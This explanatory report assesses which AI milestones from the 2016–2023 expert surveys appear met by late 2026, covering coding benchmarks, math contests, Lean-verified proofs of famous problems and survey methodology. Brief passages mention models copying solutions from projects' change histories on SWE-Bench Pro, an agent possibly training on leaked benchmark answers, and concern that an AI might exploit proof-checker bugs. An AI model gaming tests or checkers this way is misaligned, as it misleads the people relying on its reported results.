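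OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The benchmark's answers seemed to have leaked less, and no model OpenAI checked could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

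About 30% of the tasks were faulty. Like the earlier tasks, they came from real software projects and were often too strict, vague or misleading. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' recorded change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Either figure would make a score in the 80s hard to interpret.

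There was no agreed successor when OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI called for new benchmarks built by experienced software engineers. Earlier in the year it had pointed to GDPval as a model. In GDPval, professionals write new tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the work as a whole. This avoids leaks and overly narrow tests but costs much more than automated grading. Live contests also avoid leaks, but they do not test work on large code bases.

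As a result, the clearest scores from the second half of 2026 are for contest problems, but most of the survey milestones are closer to the work SWE-bench was meant to measure.

### Which milestones AI has met

AI has met the milestone for writing simple Python code. A system that solves new AtCoder problems can also write quicksort. The contest results weaken the objection that models only copy sorting code they have seen, because nobody had published solutions to those problems. Contest judges do not check that code is concise and readable, which the milestone requires, but this is easy to achieve in a program of about ten lines. Language models could do it by the time Levermore scored the 2016 tasks in early 2023.

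**Building a payment website** is a larger job, but a routine one. Payment companies supply ready-made code for taking cards, so most of the work is connecting standard parts correctly. AI that can fix bugs in a code base the size of Django's should be able to do that, and a leading lab could very likely get an agent to build such a site in late 2026.

On an ordinary reading, AI has very probably met the milestone. The main room for dispute is the word "secure". Anyone can check in a minute that a payment goes through, but it takes an expert review to check that an attacker can't steal card details, and the survey sets no standard for how thorough that review should be. A smaller objection is that the AI isn't fully autonomous, since somebody has to open an account with the payment company, but most judges would treat the account details as part of the specifications.

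**Security flaw.** The AI has to find the flaw as well as fix it, whereas a SWE-bench task starts with a bug report. There is good evidence that AI can do both. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for autonomous security systems in August 2025. It reported that the systems found 18 real, previously unknown flaws in open-source software and supplied patches for 11.

Expert teams had spent two years building these systems, far more work than giving a chatbot a one-sentence request. That matters little, because the milestone is about what a top lab could get AI to do within a year. It also requires only one flaw, of any severity, in one widely used project. AI has almost certainly met the milestone, even if some of its patches would not satisfy a project's maintainers.

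**Fine-tuning.** NVIDIA's olympiad work is a good example of the task, although people did it, not an AI. Training the smaller model on 1.2 million worked solutions written by another model raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 olympiad from 130 points to 280. The survey milestone is much less demanding, because any improvement on the chosen benchmark counts and the AI may pick a model that is easy to improve.

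AI agents were doing harder work of this kind by early 2025. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine learning tasks, including making code run faster and reducing a model's prediction errors. The research organisation METR created it and compared AI agents with skilled engineers, some from leading AI companies. Binksmith and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini, given 32 hours in total, beat the median engineer on average across five of the tasks. A much stronger model in late 2026 should easily be able to fine-tune a language model for a small gain.

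The survey's wording does not rule out an agent training the model on leaked benchmark answers, which would raise the model's score without making it more useful. A sensible judge would still reject this.

The evidence on replicating papers is more mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference, starting with no code. The best agent earned 21% of the marks. On a smaller set of papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning earned 41% after 48 hours of work.

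Those scores are now very old for this field. The milestone is also easier than PaperBench in one respect, because the Reproducibility Challenge accepts reports that test a paper's main claims without repeating every experiment. AI can probably now do this for many papers that need only modest computing power. But the survey's milestone is to replicate "a study", which could mean one suitable paper or any paper the AI is given. AI probably hasn't met the stricter version yet, since some papers leave out details that readers can't reconstruct.

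In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI ran an early test of the research paper milestone. With the organisers' agreement, it submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received review scores high enough for acceptance. This falls short of the milestone because workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference and because people chose which three papers to submit.

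Models have improved greatly since then, and the required standard is lower than it may sound. Leading conferences accept thousands of papers a year, reviewers often disagree, and the milestone only asks for work that "could be accepted", even if AI can't produce it routinely. It seems more likely than not that a top lab could now get AI to write such a paper on a question that suits it. Doing so reliably on any question would be harder. Judging which results are important is part of research, and none of the six models that the research group Epoch AI tested on its own work in November 2026 met the standard it expects of its staff.

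## How far AI has matched expert mathematicians

AI now outscores all but the very best students in mathematics contests, and it has settled open problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The surveys cover both achievements, as well as whether AI can routinely prove new theorems good enough for a top journal, without help, and come up with the theorems itself. The evidence is still thin only for AI coming up with the theorems.

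These standards differ in how much anyone knows beforehand. A contest problem has a known solution, and the people who set it believe a strong student can find it in an hour or two. Before a new theorem is proved, nobody knows how long a proof would be or even whether the statement is true. Many very good mathematicians have also tried and failed to solve the famous open problems.

### Contest problems

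The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary school students six problems over two days. Each solution is a written proof worth up to seven points, so the maximum score is 42. Graders give partial credit for incomplete arguments.

Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the Olympiad's rules. But the systems worked under easier conditions than the students. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

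A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit. Both solved the first five problems and scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. Neither solved the sixth, which a handful of students did. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, and OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's.

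In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores of 42. Because nobody can score higher, the Olympiad can no longer show whether AI is better than the best students.

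The survey milestone is about a different contest, the Putnam, which has 12 problems and a maximum of 120 points. In many years the median entrant scores two points or fewer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model scored 118 on the 2024 exam, on which the top human score was 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year by then, so the model could have seen solutions in training. The start-up Axiom avoided this risk by testing its system, AxiomProver, on the new exam in December 2025. AxiomProver solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the students' time limit. It wrote its proofs in Lean, which checks proofs automatically, so no grader had to decide whether a step was convincing.

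The milestone requires AI only to perform as well as the best entrants, with no time limit. AI had met it by the end of 2025.

### FrontierMath

Most contest problems need little mathematics beyond the undergraduate level. Epoch AI created the benchmark FrontierMath to test more advanced mathematics with problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematicians wrote about 350 new problems for it. About 300, in Tiers 1 to 3, range from very hard undergraduate exercises to problems that could take a specialist days. The other 50, in Tier 4, are closer to small research projects.

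Every problem has one definite answer that is hard to guess, such as a very large whole number. The model can write and run code while it works, and a script compares its final answer with the author's. Nobody marks the reasoning, so a model can earn full credit by spotting a pattern and assuming that it continues. This is a useful skill in research, but it doesn't prove that the answer is right. A model with the right idea also gets no credit if it makes an arithmetic slip in the last line.

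When Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. By March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of Tier 4 in Epoch's tests. That model is now several releases old, and later systems have solved problems that no mathematician could, so the best late-2026 model would very likely score far higher. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of the problems. Epoch withholds some, which lets it check whether a model does suspiciously well on the ones OpenAI has seen.

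### From Erdős problems to hundreds of papers

Much of the early evidence on new theorems came from the more than a thousand open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They vary widely in difficulty, and some had received almost no attention. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website tracking the problems, pointed out that other people had already published those solutions. AI did better in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument for problem 728 and Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, considered the work more or less autonomous, but warned that many of Erdős's problems were obscure rather than hard.

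The unit distance problem, which is well known, asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with what Smithsonian magazine calls a clever solution. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Gowers noted the solution drew on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

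According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Levent Alpöge reported over the summer that Anthropic's Fable model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebraic geometry problem that had been open for 87 years. OpenAI announced ten results on 1 August, released 722 papers on 6 October and added three more results on 26 October.

### Are these the theorems the survey asked for?

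The survey's milestone requires theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today", and the best of these results are well above that standard in quality. The October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao called it the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years", and according to TechSpot it would have deserved a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, if a person had produced it.

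Journals also expect papers to be readable. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, quotes remarks that most of the October papers were hard to read even for experts. This looks easy to fix in at least some cases. According to the same remarks, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of one of the most important papers and got one.

Whether AI meets the "routinely" condition depends on how many of the 722 papers are good enough, and nobody seems to have sorted them by quality. With so many papers, that hardly matters. If only one in ten reached the standard of a top journal, that would be about 70 papers, more than the *Annals of Mathematics* prints in a typical year. The error rate also seems low so far. A sign error has invalidated three of the papers, none of which had Lean code. On a stricter reading, "routinely" might mean that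 most attempts succeed. OpenAI's count of papers doesn't show how often the model failed, but the survey doesn't clearly require that information either.

The evidence for "autonomously" is good in some individual cases. On 23 November three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted a faster method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the smallest total length that connect every point in a network. A randomised method already ran in time proportional to the size of the network, and researchers had spent decades looking for one that does so without randomness. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports the three as writing that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to check the argument and then simplify it.

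Author lines are much weaker evidence of whether humans helped. OpenAI has put no human names on its mathematical results since May, but a spokesperson said one paper had none because it came from "everyone at OpenAI". Quanta Magazine reports that about half of all new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI. Most of those papers presumably have human authors who did a good part of the thinking.

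The survey's last requirement is that the system also come up with the theorems. The best-known results of 2026 don't meet it, because people had posed the questions, in some cases before the Second World War. An AI that proves a hard theorem does invent many smaller statements along the way, and some of those might deserve their own paper. But that still falls short of deciding, without a given problem to solve, that a statement would be worth knowing.

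Choosing a theorem is arguably the easy part. A lab could tell an agent to search the literature, pick an open question and answer it, and current models can surely do this. Whether picking someone else's question counts as coming up with a theorem is a matter of taste, though the survey's wording suggests it doesn't. A lab could also have a model generate thousands of its own conjectures, prove what it can, and keep the most interesting, but it is doubtful that the model could judge what other mathematicians would find interesting. The whole milestone still seems more likely than not to be feasible in the surveys' sense, although the public record mostly shows AI answering questions rather than posing them.

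### What Lean checks, and what it leaves to people

Nearly all the confidence in the famous results of autumn 2026 comes from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. An ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and has so many steps that a computer is necessary. The proof's author, human or AI, writes both the theorem and its proof as code. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks every step, regardless of the author's reputation or the proof's length.

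But Lean doesn't check whether the code expresses the theorem people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses the "natural numbers", which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement as written is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

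That mistake would do little harm, because no proof of a false statement would pass. A version that was true but much easier to prove than the real theorem would be more dangerous. A person therefore has to read the statement, which can be a big job. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved Millennium problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's standard library. In the autumn Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

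A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem. About 290 of OpenAI's 722 October papers had Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a special case from later in the paper. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of translating mathematics into Lean but warn that rushing it could cause lasting damage. Errors in definitions are an obvious risk, because later proofs build on those definitions.

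The kernel could have bugs. AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem would exploit one instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to. He still wrote a new checker, con-leche, and provided a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

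The Riemann hypothesis gave these safeguards a serious test. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers did the following within about a day:

- They used the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which experts in number theory had vetted long before.
- Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same result.
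- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check on all 175,187 files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof relies on no extra assumptions. Very few proofs have been checked this much, and there is no reasonable doubt that this one is correct.

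### The famous problems of autumn 2026

AI settled four famous problems in eleven weeks. The survey's milestone requires AI to solve one long-standing open problem "without more input from humans", and the four results vary widely in how closely they match that description.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Who settled it | Without more human input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI | Probably, on a lenient reading |
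| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI's AI | Unclear |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Claude | No |
| 23 November | VP versus VNP | Anthropic's Claude, then OpenAI's AI a few hours later | Probably |

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid motion allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed at some point in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the two that would show the motion always stays smooth, and gave other groups the two that would show it can break down. Meanwhile, a group of nearly 100 agents had solved an easier problem, about fluids without friction, in around 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. Later, the staff used Codex, the company's coding agent,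 to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. In the winning answer, a vortex spirals inward, getting longer and thinner as it speeds up.

People therefore decided where to direct the computing power and when to combine results, as a research director would. But OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own work, so staff seem to have relayed mathematics rather than contributed any. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) on this problem alone, and staff can have read only a tiny fraction of that while it was happening. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

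The solution drew on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, who had worked out how to stack an infinite series of well-behaved flows so that the combination breaks down. Their method needed an outside force too jagged for the official problem, and the missing step was to make the force smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Using their work doesn't count against the milestone, since any mathematician who solved the problem would also have used published work.

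Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models, and Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI or its agents may have benefited from their unpublished work with those models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models, though it considers this unlikely. It says it began the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, which was a small hint that the problem was within reach.

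**The Unique Games Conjecture** concerns a puzzle in which each of many points must be given one of several colours. Rules link some pairs of points, and under each rule the colour of one point determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying a colour for one point and following the links. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold from those in which almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If the conjecture is true, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is also NP-hard for many practical optimisation problems.

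OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture with its October papers, along with a Lean version. According to Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That suggests the AI did more than fill in the last step of someone else's plan. But it isn't clear what instructions the system had or whether anyone steered it, even though the paper has no human names on it.

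The **Riemann hypothesis** concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if they do, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. A week before Alpöge published a proof, crowd forecasters still expected one around 2035.

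This is the result with the most human guidance. Mathematicians proved a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis long ago, and one of the proofs uses functions that equal zero several times over at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge guided the search from a toy version of the problem to the real one. Claude then proposed, among many other steps, a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, each imitating one repeated zero. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

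The collaboration's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Six weeks is very short for a problem that had been open since 1859, so most of the technical work must have been Claude's. But Alpöge's guidance counts as human input, and Quanta Magazine notes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required his expertise. Claude might have found the proof alone with more time or more attempts, but nobody has shown that it would have.

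**VP versus VNP** is less well known than the others but may be the best match for the milestone. It concerns two formulas for combining the numbers in a square grid. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid with n rows, both are sums of n! products:

determinant = Σ ± a₁σ(1) × a₂σ(2) × … × aₙσ(n)

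permanent = Σ a₁σ(1) × a₂σ(2) × … × aₙσ(n)

Here σ runs over all the ways of choosing one number from each row without using a column twice. The determinant differs only in its minus signs, which allow shortcuts that let a computer calculate it quickly even for a large grid. No comparable shortcut is known for the permanent.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no fast way to compute the permanent using only addition and multiplication. VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be computed with a reasonable number of these operations. VNP contains VP, and the permanent is among VNP's hardest members. If the permanent is not in VP, the two classes differ.

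Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). A "reasonable number" of operations is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰⁰. Any such power equals 2 to the power of k log n for some fixed k, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n however large k is. The bound therefore eventually exceeds any reasonable number, though it is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known methods take. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the proof as splitting the problem into two cases and handling one of them by diagonalisation, a 19th-century technique. The proof makes almost no use of the elaborate geometric programme that mathematicians had built partly to solve this problem.

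*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Helping with the presentation afterwards doesn't count as helping to solve the problem, so this meets the condition unless staff also steered the search. Anthropic's description gives no sign that they did.

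OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. The two proofs share some ideas but differ in important steps. Four hours is very little time to write and formalise a proof from scratch, so OpenAI had probably finished most of the work already. Because the two companies reached the same result separately, it is less likely that either was just lucky.

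VP versus VNP is not a Millennium problem, but the survey gives those only as examples of long-standing open problems, and this one had been open for 47 years. If a Millennium problem is required, the case rests on Navier–Stokes and depends on accepting the message-passing. AI has probably met the milestone under either reading, unless a judge both requires a Millennium problem and rules out the message-passing.

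### Why P versus NP is still open

P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. Researchers had treated Valiant's conjecture, its algebraic counterpart, as an easier preliminary problem since the late 1970s, but proving it did not lead directly to a proof for P versus NP.

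The obstacle is that a real computer can do much more than add and multiply. Computational Complexity gives an example of the difference. One can test whether an algebraic formula is always zero by putting in random numbers, which is quick and almost always gives the right answer. The corresponding question for formulas in logic, whether any combination of true and false values makes the formula true, is one of the hardest problems in NP. A proof that something is impossible with addition and multiplication may therefore not apply to a computer that can also use logic.

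Fortnow concludes that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson, another complexity theorist, was far less willing to rule out a proof of P ≠ NP in the near future. He lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve. That refutation is a reason to be cautious about expert opinion in this area. Shortly afterwards, the VP versus VNP proofs led him to raise his confidence only to 96%.

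### Proofs that nobody understands yet

A proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping people understand why. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge also had the AI write out the argument in ordinary language. TechSpot reports that the result ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he called it "slop".

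On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. The 265-page version of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements, without fully proving any of them. So the outline of the argument was becoming clear within days, but mathematicians could not yet follow it from beginning to end.

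Using AI does not always make a proof unreadable. No mathematician had checked the 70-page VP versus VNP paper when Anthropic posted it, but Fortnow was able to describe its strategy the next day. The length of the Riemann proof probably has more to do with how much number theory it draws on and how soon Alpöge released it than with the use of AI.

None of this affects whether AI has solved a famous problem, because the survey's milestone requires only a solution, not an explanation. It matters more for publishable theorems, because journals rely on referees who can follow an argument. Few editors would have accepted the Riemann proof in its original form, however certain its conclusion was.

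Whether AI matches expert mathematicians also depends on which parts of their work are compared. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine several jobs: having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and answering further questions. AI can now come up with the idea and write the text, and it can often answer questions, but people still have to take responsibility. Hexagon, a new website for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each submission and asks how much of the paper that person understands.

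## What AI researchers predicted in surveys from 2016 to 2023

In each survey since 2016, AI researchers expected AI to write quicksort code and win at Angry Birds within about ten years, and to prove publishable theorems much later. Between 2016 and 2023, they moved their mathematics forecasts more than a decade earlier and their forecasts for most other tasks later. The exact years depend on how the survey teams asked the question and combined the answers. For example, two ways of summarising the 2016 answers on publishable theorems give 2059 and 2066.

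### Four surveys of conference authors

Grace and colleagues ran the first survey in May and June 2016. They invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate one, which they describe in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

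| Survey | Whom the team invited | Invitations | Responses | Response rate | Narrow tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | All 2015 NIPS and ICML authors | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 32 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2018 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | Many reworded |
| 2022 | A random half of 2021 NeurIPS and ICML authors | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 32 |
| 2023 | 2022 authors from five conferences and one journal | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 39 |

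Zhang and colleagues also went back to people from the 2016 survey. Of the 296 researchers whose forecasts they report, 49 had answered both surveys, so the team could see how individuals had changed their minds. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts similarly contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey. But because Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, AI Impacts treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own, and the table of dates below omits the 2019 survey.

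Each respondent in the other three surveys got four tasks at random, which kept the questionnaire short but meant fewer answers per task. In 2016, between 24 and 52 people considered each task, including 31 for publishable theorems and 45 for the Putnam contest. This rose to roughly 90 per task in 2022 and about 250 in 2023, so a few unusual respondents affect the 2023 dates much less.

The 2023 survey seems to be the latest in the series, since a journal article that Grace and colleagues published in October 2025 covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys and mentions no later one. The most recent forecasts therefore seem to date from October 2023, before any AI had reached even silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

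### Who did not answer

More than four in five of the people invited to take the 2023 survey did not respond. If their views on AI differ from those of the people who responded, the results are skewed.

The organisers tried to attract people regardless of their opinions, so their emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", although they also linked to earlier surveys. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering it to one random group of 1,003 people and not to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

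Both teams also looked up public information on people who had ignored the invitation. In 2016 the respondents were somewhat more junior. On average, they had started their doctorates 8.6 years earlier and had about 2,700 citations, while non-respondents had started theirs 11.1 years earlier and had about 4,500. Grace and colleagues call these differences small. The citation gap doesn't look small, but it probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

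The largest difference between respondents and non-respondents in 2023 was in where they worked. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Their underrepresentation might make the survey's dates too late, because the strongest models come from companies, and some company staff see results months before anyone else. Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they checked had no significant link with answers about HLMI. They do not report the same check for the narrow tasks, where inside knowledge of current models would be more useful.

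People with strong views about advanced AI may also have been more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues point out that only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. But another 30% or so had given the subject "a lot" of thought, for a total of 1,113 people in the top two categories. The figure is also hard to interpret because the corresponding share among researchers who didn't take part is unknown.

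The 2023 survey also invited researchers from outside the two original conferences, but this is a smaller concern. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups, and their 50% dates for quicksort, Angry Birds, the Putnam and publishable theorems differed by half a year or less.

### From three answers to one date

Both forms of the question yield three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. The team first removes unusable answers. In 2023 it dropped 555 of nearly 17,800 sets of answers because the probability of success fell over time, which is impossible, and another 568 because they were incomplete. It kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years.

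Next, the team fits a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve gives the probability F that the task is feasible within t years:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches or compresses it in time, and the constant Γ(k) makes the probability eventually approach 100%. With only k and θ to adjust, the curve usually can't pass exactly through all three points. In 2016 the team chose the k and θ that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the points.

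The team then averages the curves year by year, giving each respondent equal weight regardless of which form of the question they answered, and takes the date when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

### An example with two respondents

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, estimate when AI will be able to do a task. Ana gives AI a 10% chance of doing it within 2 years, 50% within 5 and 90% within 10. Ben thinks it will take eight times as long, so he gives the same chances for 16, 40 and 80 years.

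A gamma curve with k = 3 comes within one percentage point of all these answers. For that value of k, the formula simplifies to

F(t) = 1 − e⁻ˣ(1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/θ

with θ = 1.87 for Ana and θ = 14.96 for Ben. Their curves and the average are then as follows:

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | Under 1% | 25% |
| 12 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 22.5 | Nearly 100% | 19% | 60% |
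| 40 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 75% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after 12 years, but the median of the two people's own 50% answers (5 and 40 years) is 22.5 years. Both are fair summaries of the same six numbers.

The gap arises because the median is calculated from only one number per person, which doesn't reflect how sure they are. After 12 years, Ana is almost certain that AI can do the task. Ben still gives it only a 5% chance, but that is enough to bring the average up to 50%.

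In the 2016 survey, the averaged curves gave earlier dates than the medians for quicksort, Angry Birds, the Putnam and theorems, but a later date for HLMI, 45 years away instead of 40. The HLMI median covers only respondents who were given fixed probabilities, while the averaged curve also includes those given fixed years, whose answers tend to be later.

### The predicted dates

The table gives the 50% dates for the six milestones. The averaged-curve dates come from Grace and colleagues. The medians come from Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the 2016 and 2022 surveys task by task. His 2016 figures for Angry Birds and theorems match the median answers of 4 and 50 years on the fixed-probabilities form, so his medians probably leave out everyone who got the fixed-years form.

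| Milestone | 2016, averaged curves | 2016, median answer | 2022, median answer | 2023, averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2028 or earlier |
| Payment website | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 2028 or earlier |
| Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | 2028 or earlier |
| Putnam contest | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier |
| Publishable theorems | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 |
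| Long-unsolved problem | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 |

Some of the 2023 entries are limits because Grace and colleagues give exact figures in their text only for tasks more than ten years away. They show the nearer tasks in a chart, ordered by 50% date. Quicksort is first, Angry Birds third and the payment website fourteenth. The payment website had at least an even chance by 2028, so the other two must have had one by then too. The Putnam is thirtieth of the 39 tasks, near the end of those that respondents expected within ten years.

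Only columns that use the same method are comparable. The theorem date moved from 2037 in the 2022 survey to 2045 in the 2023 survey, but the first is a median and the second comes from averaged curves, so the difference doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic. When Grace and colleagues compared fixed-probabilities answers from the two years using the same method, the expected wait for theorems had hardly changed.

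Respondents gave the long-unsolved problem the latest date of all 39 tasks, 2050. That is three years after the survey's 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though HLMI would have to include solving such problems.

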